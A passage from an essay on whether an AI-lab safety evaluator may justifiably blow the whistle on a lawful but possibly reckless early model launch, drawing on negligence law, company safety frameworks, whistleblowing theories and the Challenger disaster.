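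People who agree on all three figures might still disagree about the delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will. The second option has half the expected deaths, calculated by multiplying the chance by the number of deaths, but a person may reasonably prefer the first out of a special wish to avoid large disasters. An evaluator with this attitude could want the delay even at 0.3 points without having made an arithmetic error.

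A developer may object, often correctly, that nobody can put a number on P. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for the actions of AI agents, warns against assuming that developers can accurately predict the benefits of their products but cannot predict the harms. If a company forecast the revenue from an early launch but made no attempt to estimate the potential harm, its managers did not really weigh the risk, and they can hardly defend the launch as a considered judgment.

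Numbers can support a charge of recklessness when all credible estimates lead to the same conclusion. If every competent person who had seen the evidence put the reduction at between 2 and 6 percentage points, PL would be between $200 million and $600 million, at least five times the cost of waiting. Refusing the delay would then be hard to defend using any of those estimates. An insider who has only her own estimate should find out what colleagues who disagree with her about AI in general think of this particular test.

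### Evidence that depends less on the estimate

Insiders often have no agreed range of that kind. They may have better evidence about what the managers knew and how they behaved.

A test result that managers saw and ignored is good evidence of awareness. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame for harm done by AI systems, argues that a developer has a duty to act on available safety logs and risk assessments. But acting on a result does not always mean stopping a launch. Evaluations produce false alarms, and the managers may have seen a second test that contradicted the first, or been told by an engineer that a new safeguard dealt with the problem. An evaluator who receives no reply cannot tell whether anyone considered her result. Her case is stronger if the managers gave reasons unrelated to the danger. OpenAI's executives reportedly cited the schedule when staff warned them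 about monitoring, whereas one would expect people who had examined the risk and found it small to say so.

Relying on test results also favours companies that test less, since a company cannot ignore the result of a test it never ran. In the case of the evaluator whose test was shortened, the managers saw no alarming result about the power grid because they cancelled the tests that might have produced one. Her own written warning can supply some of the missing evidence. Once she has told the managers what the cancelled tests were for, they cannot say that the possibility of such a result never occurred to them, although they can still say that they thought it remote.

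Concealing a result suggests that managers knew about it and expected someone to object. In the barge case, the absent attendant had made up a story to explain where he was, and Hand took this as positive evidence that he had no excuse. A manager who removes a bad result from a report to the board invites the same inference. Withholding a result from the public is much weaker evidence, because details of how a model helped to plan an attack could help an attacker, and companies keep many harmless things secret from competitors. Concealment matters more if managers hid the result from the directors or safety staff whose job was to review the launch. Even then, people sometimes hide results that are merely embarrassing, so the insider still needs separate evidence that the danger was substantial. Openness doesn't make a risky decision safe either, so OpenAI's candour about Astra does not settle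 whether releasing it was reckless.

If a company crosses a danger threshold it published, an insider can cite the company's own standard as evidence of recklessness, whether or not that standard is legally binding. The company may have set the threshold before it was under pressure to meet a launch date. But this evidence is limited, because the threshold may have been a poor guess that the company had good reason to abandon after learning more.

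Companies do change their thresholds, and outsiders often cannot tell why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives an example from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. The timing looks bad, but it does not show why xAI removed them, and the company had never adopted the draft as its final policy. Anthropic, by contrast, published long explanations when it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. An insider may know why a threshold changed, because she may have seen the discussion that led to it. Moving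 a threshold because a finished model has crossed it is much harder to defend than moving it because the old test measured the wrong thing.

### Comparison with rivals

If four companies spend six weeks testing similar models and a fifth spends two, the fifth company's managers will struggle to argue that commercial pressure made a longer test impossible, since their rivals face the same pressure. The comparison helps show whether the company departed grossly from proper conduct. It can mislead if the company's model is less capable than the others, or if the company thoroughly tested the same abilities in an earlier version. The insider also needs to know what the rivals actually do, which is difficult because she usually works for only one company.

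The best public evidence of industry standards is in developers' safety frameworks, which show a common standard on some questions and hardly any on others. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Ten of the twelve earned at least half marks for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Most companies monitor two to four kinds of danger from a short list that includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A developer that had no procedure for approving a launch, or never tested whether its models could help with cyberattacks, would therefore stand out.

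There is no such agreement on how much risk is too much. Every company scored below 25% for defining the level of risk it would accept, mostly because the frameworks use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Some frameworks have become vaguer. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI dangerously accelerating AI research, whereas the later version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The evaluator could use the common standard to show that a developer ought to test for attacks on infrastructure, but not to show that two weeks was too short.

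These scores measure written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the evaluation report that its framework had led people to expect. The percentages are also low partly because the benchmark is demanding, and the researchers themselves call it aspirational. SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

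The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a later comparison of nine companies published in July, found much the same pattern. Five companies had published frameworks and four, including DeepSeek and Mistral, had not. The index's reviewers found that the published thresholds were rarely quantitative, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. The grades, none above C+, should therefore be treated with some care, but whether a company has published a framework or deleted a promise from one is much less a matter of opinion.

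Several frameworks also make a company's duties depend on what its competitors do. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind may justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose, and the version of Anthropic's policy they studied let the company relax its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones. The case for such clauses is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage without stopping a careless one, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out. But if every developer measures itself against the others, they can all become less careful without any of them falling below the rest.

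### When a whole industry is careless

American law has dealt with an industry-wide failure of this kind before. In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Forecasters had broadcast a warning, but neither tug received it because the masters' own radio sets did not work. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device and that an industry "never may set its own tests".

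Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) apply the case to frontier AI in *Catastrophic Liability*, arguing that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even when most of an industry does something else. On this view, the evaluator's managers could not defend a two-week test merely by proving that every rival also takes two weeks.

Hand, however, had unusually good evidence that the precaution was worth taking. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable. Four other tows on the same route had taken shelter after an earlier, milder forecast, and the master of the Montrose testified that he would have too if he had heard the later one. This left little room for reasonable dispute about B or P. Nobody can say with the same confidence what four more weeks of testing would have revealed about a new model.

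Hand also noted that the tugs' owner had no settled custom to rely on. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and he thought this enough to show that the ones without were "too slack". AI developers are in a similar position with many precautions. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which means that at least one company has promised to do much of what most others leave out. Hand's reasoning would go too far if it were read strictly, as making a developer careless wherever any other company promised more. As Stelling and colleagues point out, companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

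The tug case was also about negligence, and recklessness is harder to show. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that developers who follow accepted industry standards will have a defence against a claim of recklessness. This is compatible with Hand's ruling, because a manager who does what all his competitors do may be failing to take reasonable care, but his conduct is hard to call a gross departure from the norm. The defence is not complete, since the Code's standard is a law-abiding person, not a typical AI executive. It would be weakest for executives who have publicly called the risk grave, because they cannot claim to have been unaware of it. In general, though, an insider whose real complaint is about the whole industry has a better case for calling its practice negligent than for calling her own managers reckless.

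### Whether a risk wrongs the people who bear it

Nobody asked the people who depend on the power grid to consent to the shortened test. This bears on whether the risk was justified, since a person may accept a danger for herself that others have no right to impose on her. But people constantly impose risks on strangers without asking, for example by driving through a town, so lack of consent alone cannot make a decision reckless. It is also no evidence about P or about what the managers knew.

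Suppose the model is launched early and nothing goes wrong. If the managers have wronged nobody, the evaluator was only predicting a wrong, and her prediction failed. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) hold that exposing another person to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk is morally wrong whatever the consequences. They want the law to let people sue over such a risk even when it leads to no harm, which they cannot do at present. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek also holds that imposing a risk is wrong unless something justifies it. According to a review of his work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he sets aside side effects such as the distress of knowing about the danger.

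An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports them. Engineers decide not to reinforce a bridge before sending one very heavy load over it, despite a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse. It holds. If only results mattered, their decision would have been right, but hardly anyone believes it was. Sceptics can agree that the engineers behaved badly and still deny that they wronged anyone in particular, since the people on the bridge got home unhurt and may never have known they were in danger.

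A right not to be put at risk is hard to defend when the risks are small. If every increase in the chance of someone's death violated their rights, nobody could drive a car without doing so. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm would still violate a right, and saw no convincing place to draw the line. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that such a right seems untenable unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

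Sven Ove Hansson, another philosopher, has proposed a way around this problem, which the encyclopedia also describes. He argues that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but they all gain from being allowed to drive. Releasing a frontier model is less reciprocal, because most people who would suffer in a blackout will never release a model. The developer can reply that many of them use its products or benefit from other people's use of them. Whether that is a fair return depends on how great the risk is and who would pay for the damage, so the argument still depends partly on the disputed estimate of P. But Hansson's approach would require the managers to justify the risk to the people on the grid, and a year without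 an attack would not be a justification.

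## Whether justified whistleblowing requires wrongdoing

If managers wrong the people who rely on the power grid by launching a model too soon, the evaluator whose test was shortened can report a wrong, though not a crime. Otherwise she can report only a danger, and theorists of whistleblowing disagree about whether a danger is enough to justify it. Most of them had fraud, corruption or secret surveillance in mind, so readers often have to infer their answers from conditions written for those cases.

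### What the word covers

Near and Miceli define whistleblowing as the disclosure of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices", so a practice needs to meet only one of the three descriptions. Their paper models how people who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing decide whether to report it and how employers react, but it provides no criteria for judging whether they were right to speak. An evaluator who reports the two-week test because she sincerely thinks it is immoral fits their definition, even if her managers broke no law.

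Peter Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, proposed a deliberately narrower definition. The philosopher Candice Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, breaks Jubb's definition into six elements: someone intentionally releases information; that person has or had privileged access to it; it concerns wrongdoing that somebody is deliberately concealing; the target is an organisation; the recipient is an outside body that could correct the wrong; and the information enters the public domain.

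Jubb treats a whistleblower's disclosure as an indictment, which distinguishes the whistleblower from an informer who names someone in exchange for a shorter prison sentence. Because an indictment must accuse someone of wrongdoing, a person who reports a danger but grants that her managers did nothing wrong is not a whistleblower in his sense. But the accusation can be a moral one, and it can concern wrongdoing that the discloser only suspects or anticipates, so the evaluator could count as a whistleblower before any attack occurred.

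Jubb's other elements exclude more of the AI cases than his requirement of wrongdoing does. Aschenbrenner sent his security memo to OpenAI's board, and the two employees who warned about poor monitoring spoke to executives, so none of those warnings went to an outsider, as Jubb's definition requires. However, Jubb requires only that whistleblowers have access, not that they be employees. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, read him as allowing people who don't belong to an organisation to blow the whistle on it. A METR researcher whom OpenAI had allowed to see its records would meet the access requirement.

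Other writers define the subject of a disclosure more broadly. John Boatright, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, adds conduct "opposed in some significant way to the public interest", which could easily describe a dangerous but lawful launch. The choice of definition doesn't change the evaluator's reasons for disclosing. If Jubb's definition is right, her disclosure isn't whistleblowing, but it may still be justified.

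Philosophers often assume that whistleblowing needs to be justified. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, points out that this treats whistleblowing as wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, and asks what the wrong is. Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, rejects the assumption and argues that one could just as well presume whistleblowing is right, which would also be a mistake. But an evaluator who blows the whistle on an AI developer has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and breaking a promise requires a reason whatever one presumes about whistleblowing in general.

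### Preventing serious harm

The business ethicist Richard De George made harm the main condition for justified whistleblowing. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* calls his criteria the standard framework in business ethics. Under these criteria, an employee may go public if the firm, "through its product or policy", will do serious or considerable harm to its employees or the public. She must first report the threat to her immediate supervisor and make her moral concern known. If the supervisor does nothing effective, she must try the firm's other internal channels, up to the board if necessary.

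De George set two further conditions for a duty to go public. According to a summary on LLRX, a legal research website, the employee needs documented evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer, and good reason to believe that going public will bring about the changes that prevent the harm.

None of these conditions mentions the law, or even wrongdoing. One of De George's examples was the Ford Pinto, a lawful car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Federal safety standards did not yet cover such collisions when Ford designed the car. De George argued in 1981 that engineers should tell managers about their safety worries but were not obliged to insist that managers accept their standards.

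De George's criteria therefore cover lawful but reckless conduct fairly easily, but they are harder to apply to some illegal conduct. A false report about a harmless model threatens nobody with serious harm, so the criteria do not clearly justify exposing it. They may justify a disclosure about a model that could help bring down a power grid, even if the company reported its tests truthfully.

De George requires that the company "will" do serious harm, but an evaluator who puts the chance of an attack at half a percent believes that her company will probably do none. On a literal reading, she may not go public, and neither may almost anyone else who warns of an unlikely disaster. It is more natural to count a small chance of a vast harm as a serious threat. Whether the condition is met then depends on the probability that she and her manager dispute, and De George gives no rule for choosing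 between their estimates.

De George requires convincing evidence only for a duty to blow the whistle. For whistleblowing to be permissible, the harm has to be real, but the employee does not have to be able to show it. Nobody can apply that test the day before a launch, because the harm is still uncertain. A workable version would require only a reasonable belief in the harm.

Few evaluators would have a duty under these criteria, since the evidence that would convince an outsider is often what the cancelled test would have produced. That may be a merit, because it would be harsh to require people to risk their jobs and health over a disputed estimate. Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, complains that De George's line between permission and duty ignores what happens to the employee. He cites interviews by Rothschild and Miethe in which two thirds of whistleblowers had lost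 their jobs or been forced to retire, and 84% suffered severe depression or anxiety.

### Taking part in a wrong

Michael Davis, a philosopher who works on engineering ethics, thought that De George had misdescribed actual whistleblowers. Many of them speak too late to prevent anything, or reveal wrongs that cause no serious injury. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes Davis's remark that they are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". He concluded that their duty comes from complicity, and that they must speak to stop contributing to a wrong.

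On his account, an insider must reveal what she learned through her work for an organisation if she belongs to it voluntarily and believes two things: that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and that her work will contribute to that wrongdoing unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

The evaluator easily meets the conditions about her work. Her two weeks of results will go into the report managers use to show they tested the model, and resigning would not withdraw them. It is less certain that the company is doing wrong. If imposing an unjustified risk is itself a wrong, as Adar and Perry hold, the company is already doing wrong on the morning of the launch, and her belief is true whatever happens later. If only actual harm counts, nobody can know whether she has a duty until it is too late to carry it out.

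Unlike De George, Davis therefore requires wrongdoing. He does not require danger, so his theory can explain why an employee should expose a false filing about a harmless model. But suppose a colleague in another division sees the memo cancelling the power-grid tests. Complicity gives her no duty to speak because she contributed nothing to the launch, even if she could prevent the same harm as someone who did. Davis does not forbid her to speak, since his theory describes when people must speak.

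### Loyalty, accusation and proof

The philosopher Sissela Bok identified three elements of whistleblowing. It is a form of dissent, so the insider should get the facts right and consider what good the disclosure can do. It is disloyal to colleagues, so the insider should try other routes first. It also accuses particular people, so the insider should treat them fairly. Bok also thought the risk should be concrete and imminent, and that a general foreboding was not enough.

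An accusation about a lawful decision can meet all these demands, because a whistleblower can accuse someone of carelessness as well as crime. The warning about OpenAI's monitoring was probably specific enough for Bok, but Coxon's fear about the whole industry was probably too general.

In a passage that Kumar and Santoro quote, Bok wrote that whistleblowing "has to remain a last alternative because of its destructive side effects". She allowed exceptions when the usual channels do not apply to the problem, when there is no time to use them, or when the institution is so corrupt or coercive that it would silence the insider. An insider at an AI developer can easily have too little time to use those channels before a launch.

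Kumar and Santoro have stricter rules about accuracy. They say a disclosure should be as informative as possible for its audience and contain nothing that the discloser knows to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. Adequate evidence means documents or other proof that could survive fact-checking. They wrote these rules for people who expose governments, but the rules suit the evaluator because they separate what she knows from what she fears. She can document the original schedule, the order to shorten it, the list of cancelled tests and her own written warning, but not a half-percent chance of an attack, which she should present as her own estimate or leave out.

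A malicious leaker could follow all these rules, so Kumar and Santoro add a condition about intent. Because motives are hard to read, they treat the condition as met if the whistleblower's expected risk of harm to herself is higher than her expected advantage. Oddly, the better a statute protects an insider from dismissal, the harder this condition is for her to meet, because she risks less by speaking.

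Bouville thinks it is a mistake to look for pure motives, since someone whose life is saved out of greed or revenge still has reason to thank the rescuer. The dispute may affect few people, because *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that moral motives appeared to play some part in at least 87% of its cases.

Kumar and Santoro's final condition, public interest, reintroduces a requirement of wrongdoing. They hold that a disclosure serves the public interest when it reveals an injustice or a violation of rights that some members of society don't know about. Disclosing an early launch meets this condition only if exposing people to the risk is an injustice to them. Their view is therefore closer to Davis's than to De George's, although they require much better evidence than De George does for whistleblowing to be permissible.

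### Making managers answer for their decisions

Bok treats whistleblowing as an emergency measure, whereas Ceva and Bocchiola (2018), in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, would make it part of an organisation's ordinary business. They argue that whistleblowing can be praiseworthy but cannot be a duty as long as it is one individual's dissent. It becomes a duty when it belongs to the practices through which members of an organisation hold each other to account.

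*Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media* (Ceva and Mokrosinska, 2022) explains how such a duty arises. Each member of an institution holds powers under a mandate, which sets what the member may decide and on what terms. Because their roles depend on each other, members owe it to each other to keep to their mandates, and they must call each other to account when something goes wrong. For example, an academic who suspects a colleague of plagiarism may ask for an explanation, and the colleague must give one even before anyone has proved anything.

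Unlike De George's criteria, this does not require the evaluator to show that the launch is dangerous before she asks why managers cut the test. She may also find a breach even if no one broke the law. If the company let its head of safety shorten tests on technical grounds, and he shortened one to beat a rival to market, he exceeded his mandate.

But a company writes its own mandates. If the board told managers to launch as soon as they thought the model ready, and they did, the institution worked as its directors intended, even if the result was dangerous. Ceva and Mokrosinska partly answer this by saying that members may press an institution to live up to ideals it currently falls short of. OpenAI's staff, for example, could appeal to its stated mission of benefiting all of humanity. Ceva and Mokrosinska also hold that people are accountable to members of other institutions in the same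 society. But their examples are mostly of public bodies and professions, and it is hard to say what mandate society has given an AI developer when no law sets one.

Scholars also disagree about how often insiders should use this kind of accountability to take a complaint outside. Bocchiola and Ceva, in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, would entrust oversight primarily to an institution's own members. Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, replies that disclosure should remain a last resort and not become a common way of holding people accountable. His point is persuasive for disclosures to the press, since a company could hardly settle an argument about testing if the losing side always published. It is much less persuasive as an objection to questioning a manager or reporting to the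 board. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, accept that the two approaches can work together, with accountability used routinely and individual dissent reserved for extraordinary cases.

### Policies the public ought to know about

Delmas, writing about leaks of classified information in a democracy, says outright that a justified disclosure need not reveal wrongdoing. She regards such leaks as presumptively wrong, a form of "political vigilantism", but thinks they can be justified under three conditions.

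Delmas proposes constraints on leaking that apply other things being equal, rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. The state must be concealing either serious wrongdoing or "programs and policies that ought to be known and deliberated about". The leaker should generally have tried lawful ways of making the information public, unless there is reason to think them useless. The leaker should also take serious precautions to minimise harm, for example by editing the documents and choosing the recipients with care.

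Delmas's examples show how broadly "programs and policies" can apply. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, leaked files that included a count of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan. Keeping the count was not wrong, but the White House had denied having it. After Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed its surveillance of Americans, one federal judge thought the programme unconstitutional and another thought it lawful. Delmas holds that this disagreement does not weaken Snowden's case, because the public ought to have known about the programme whichever judge was right. Her argument suits the evaluator unusually well, since it can justify a disclosure while reasonable people still disagree about the conduct.

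Delmas applies the other conditions with some leniency. Manning had reported a possible case of torture to a superior, who told her to drop it. In Delmas's account, Snowden did not try to go up the chain of command. But Delmas thinks he had solid reasons not to, because the government had harassed four earlier NSA employees who had used lawful channels and had prosecuted one of them, Thomas Drake.

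Delmas praises Snowden for minimising harm by working with journalists who edited the material. The diplomatic cables Manning leaked identified people who had spoken to American officials in confidence. Delmas thinks this weakens the justification for the leak but does not necessarily defeat it, given how much the leak added to public debate.

### When the secret belongs to a company

Delmas's presumption against leaking rests on a democratic state's authority to decide how power is used, including what stays secret. A company has no such authority. An employee who reveals its test schedule may break a contract and hurt her colleagues, but she does not override a decision that citizens made through their representatives. Her disclosure should therefore be easier to justify.

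The public also has a weaker claim to a company's information than to a government's. Citizens ought to debate a surveillance programme because the government runs it in their name, but a company can keep its recipes and product plans secret forever without losing legitimacy. Anyone who extends Delmas's view to companies therefore has to explain why the public should deliberate about a particular secret.

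Disclosing lawful conduct at an AI developer might be justified because a launch can endanger outsiders who had no chance to refuse the risk. It might also be justified because legislators are deciding whether voluntary promises are enough, and they cannot judge this well without knowing how companies use their discretion. These reasons would support disclosing that managers cancelled the power-grid tests, but not most of what an AI company keeps secret, such as the design of a model or the date of an unannounced product.

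Delmas's argument also depends on concealment. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so people could debate that release without a leak. The evaluator's company is harder to classify, because it promised "appropriate" testing and never said how long the tests took. This omission is not as bad as the White House's denial, but it leaves the public just as ignorant, and Delmas says such ignorance can be objectionable by itself.

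The precautions change as well. The evaluator should leave out security details, the names of junior colleagues, and anything else that would help someone attack the grid. She should also approach her managers and the board first, unless she has good reason to expect punishment or indifference. An employee at OpenAI might cite Korbak's dismissal as a reason, much as Snowden could cite Drake's prosecution. Korbak's dismissal is weaker evidence, because the reason for it is still in dispute.

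### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. Chapman University's *The Whistle Blowers* (2013) recounts that one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned his bosses and NASA officials that the seals could fail if the air was too cold. The engineers wanted to wait for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. Forecasters expected temperatures far below freezing that night.

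The engineers had evidence, but not proof, that cold made the seals more likely to leak. The worst leak so far had come on a launch at 53°F, but a seal had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, which made the link less clear. When NASA challenged their advice against launching, Thiokol's managers paused the conference call to confer. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including the head of engineering, then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. No statute set a minimum temperature, and the managers had the authority to give approval. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

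In *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*, Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican (2020) regard the relationship between individual and organisational responsibility as the main problem in the case. The engineers had argued with their managers and lost. Suppose one of them had gone further the night before the launch and telephoned a newspaper, or the senior NASA officials who would make the final decision. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that those officials did not know Thiokol had originally advised against launching, so a call might have changed their minds.

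Near and Miceli would count a call to either NASA or the newspaper as whistleblowing if the engineer thought the decision immoral or illegitimate. Jubb would count the call to the newspaper if the engineer alleged a wrong and the paper printed it. He would not count a call to NASA that never became public, although it was the more useful of the two.

De George's criteria would have permitted both calls. Lives were at stake, the engineers had already gone to their superiors, and there was no time to convene a board. It is more doubtful that the engineers had a duty to call. An impartial observer who knew about the leak at 75°F might not have been convinced, and a newspaper was unlikely to stop a launch by morning. The case for a duty to call NASA is stronger, because its officials could have stopped the launch. Bok's exception for lack of time would also have applied, and the danger was concrete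 enough to meet her standard.

Davis's account requires that the managers had done wrong before anyone died, and there is a good argument that they had. A contractor normally had to show NASA that it was safe to fly, but Boisjoly later complained that on that night the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. If accepting this reversal with seven lives at stake was seriously wrong, the engineers who had worked on the seals were contributing to that wrong.

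Davis applied his theory to Boisjoly's later testimony before the commission. The testimony could not save the crew, so Davis explained it as a refusal to take part in falsifying the record of the disaster. A defender of De George could reply that honest testimony might still protect later crews.

The reversal would also matter to Ceva and Bocchiola, because managers who approve a launch on that basis are no longer doing what a safety review is meant to do. Ceva and Bocchiola could treat a call to NASA's senior officials as a duty, since it would hold the managers accountable to the programme they served. They would have less reason to support a call to a newspaper while someone with the power to stop the launch could still be told.

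Kumar and Santoro's rules would have allowed an engineer to say that the engineers opposed the launch and that managers had overruled them, but not that the shuttle would explode. The crew had not heard about the dispute, so the disclosure would have revealed to them a risk they were about to bear. Kumar and Santoro would still ask whether that risk was an injustice.

Delmas's conditions are a poor fit for the night before the Challenger launch, because the public cannot deliberate in twelve hours. They fit the summer of 1985 better. That July, Boisjoly warned a Thiokol vice-president in writing that the seal problem could end in catastrophe and loss of life, and NASA kept flying. Flying with seals that were known to leak was a public agency's policy, and citizens could reasonably have expected to hear about it, even though a private company held much of the evidence.

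Nobody making these judgments that night could know that Challenger would explode. If the call had worked and Challenger had flown safely on a warmer day, nobody could have proved that the cold launch would have failed, and the caller might have lost his job over what looked like a false alarm. Bouville observes that people pity an employee in this position, and that pity makes sense only if he did something right. But he calls a warning that achieves nothing the wrong decision, or perhaps a right one that nobody would want to make. An engineer can't use that verdict to decide whether to give a warning, because he doesn't yet know whether anyone will listen.

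The Thiokol engineers also had better evidence than the evaluator has. They had studied damaged seals from earlier flights, whereas the tests she wants never took place. A theory that would have permitted them to speak out does not necessarily permit her to. The table shows what she would need under each theory to justify each of her possible complaints.

| Theory | False report to a state agency | Broken public promise | Lawful but allegedly reckless launch |
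|---|---|---|---|
| Near and Miceli (definition) | Covered | Covered if she thinks it immoral or illegitimate | Covered if she thinks it immoral or illegitimate |
| Jubb (definition) | Covered if she tells an outsider and it becomes public | Same, if breaking the promise was wrong | Same, if taking the risk was wrong |
| De George | Justified only if serious harm threatens | Justified only if serious harm threatens | Justified if serious harm threatens and internal channels fail |
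| Davis | Required if seriously wrong and her work contributes | Required if seriously wrong and her work contributes | Required if imposing the risk is seriously wrong and her work contributes |
| Bok | Justified as a last resort, if a concrete danger is near | Same | Same |
| Kumar and Santoro | Justified if it hides an injustice and she has proof | Same | Justified only if the risk itself is an injustice |
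| Ceva and Bocchiola | A duty to call managers to account | A duty to call managers to account | A duty only if managers misused their mandate |
| Delmas, extended to companies | Justified if serious and concealed | Justified if concealed and the public ought to debate it | Justified if concealed and the public ought to debate it |

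## The objection that the decision is not the insider's to make

An evaluator who satisfies one of these theories still has to answer an objection about authority. Her managers considered the risk, the law left the choice to them, and she lost the argument. If she discloses the test schedule because she is sure they were wrong, she substitutes her judgment for theirs. The objection applies even if she is right about the risk, because it concerns who gets to decide.

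### Leaks and the equal say of citizens

Philosophers developed the objection for government secrets. *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* (Boot 2019) bases it on the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's work. A state needs a single set of laws, but its citizens will always disagree about what it should contain, and justice requires giving each an equal say. Christiano thinks only democratic decision-making can reconcile these demands. Elected representatives act for all citizens, so an official who leaks a secret because she thinks the public should have it gives herself a larger say than other citizens have. Rahul Sagar, a political theorist whom Boot quotes, objects that leaks let "private actors" make vital national security decisions that belong to people whom citizens have endorsed, directly or indirectly.

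Boot adds that a leak differs from civil disobedience. Protesters who block a road to oppose a policy leave officials free to keep or repeal it, but an official who publishes a secret ends the secrecy at once, and no later vote can restore it.

Boot cites Delmas, who calls such leaks "political vigilantism", in support of this accusation. But Delmas thinks it inaccurate to say that leakers take power for themselves, as ordinary vigilantes do when they punish criminals in place of the police. In her view, a leaker crosses the boundary around state secrets to challenge how the government uses its power. The difference matters because a person who challenges a decision can still leave the next one to somebody else.

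Delmas also holds that the duty to respect these boundaries is strongest in democracies, where citizens drew them collectively. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei published a list of the children who had died, which his government had failed to compile. Delmas counts this as political vigilantism but does not consider it presumptively wrong, given the government's lack of legitimacy. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how strong the decision-maker's claim to decide is.

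### Whether managers have a similar claim

Nobody elected the managers of a frontier developer, so an evaluator who defies them does not directly override a democratic decision. But the managers have some indirect democratic authority, because an elected legislature could have set a minimum testing period and chose to let companies decide. If the evaluator forces the company to cancel a launch, she overrides the legislature's choice as well as her managers. Voters who object to what she did have no way to remove her, though they can change the legislature's policy through an election.

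Boot (2018), in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, gives two other reasons against leaking that do not depend on democracy. Officials promise to keep secrets, and their roles carry obligations. Both reasons apply to company employees, who sign confidentiality agreements and accept a salary for a particular job. Boot grants that nobody is bound by a promise to kill a child, but a promise to respect official secrets does not normally require anything so terrible.

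Delmas replies that the moral weight of a promise depends partly on its content, so a promise to keep a product's name secret carries more weight than a promise to keep quiet about a danger to strangers. On roles, she draws on the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, who argues that formal job rules cannot anticipate every situation. When the rules conflict with the moral responsibilities that give a job its purpose, Brownlee thinks the employee should ordinarily follow the responsibilities. The purpose of an evaluator's job is to discover dangers before the public does. Her managers could answer that she was responsible for discovering dangers and they were responsible for weighing them. That answer is fair if they did weigh them.

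Boot attributes another argument for deference to the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks the best evidence that a policy is morally acceptable is that it came from a process designed to examine that question. On this view, an official who trusts her own opinion over the result of such a process is relying on worse evidence. Boot replies that the argument fails if officials bypassed the process or the process was defective. A company could reasonably ask the evaluator to defer to independent experts who had reviewed the shortened test, but not if the only people who reviewed the launch were those responsible for its date.

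### What legislative silence means

Any authority managers gain from legislators leaving the decision to them depends on why legislators did so. Legislators may have concluded that companies understand their models better than officials do. Recent policy partly supports this reading, since both the President's June order and the state AI laws let companies decide how long safety tests should last. An employee who wants the law to require six weeks of testing can campaign for that, as any other citizen can.

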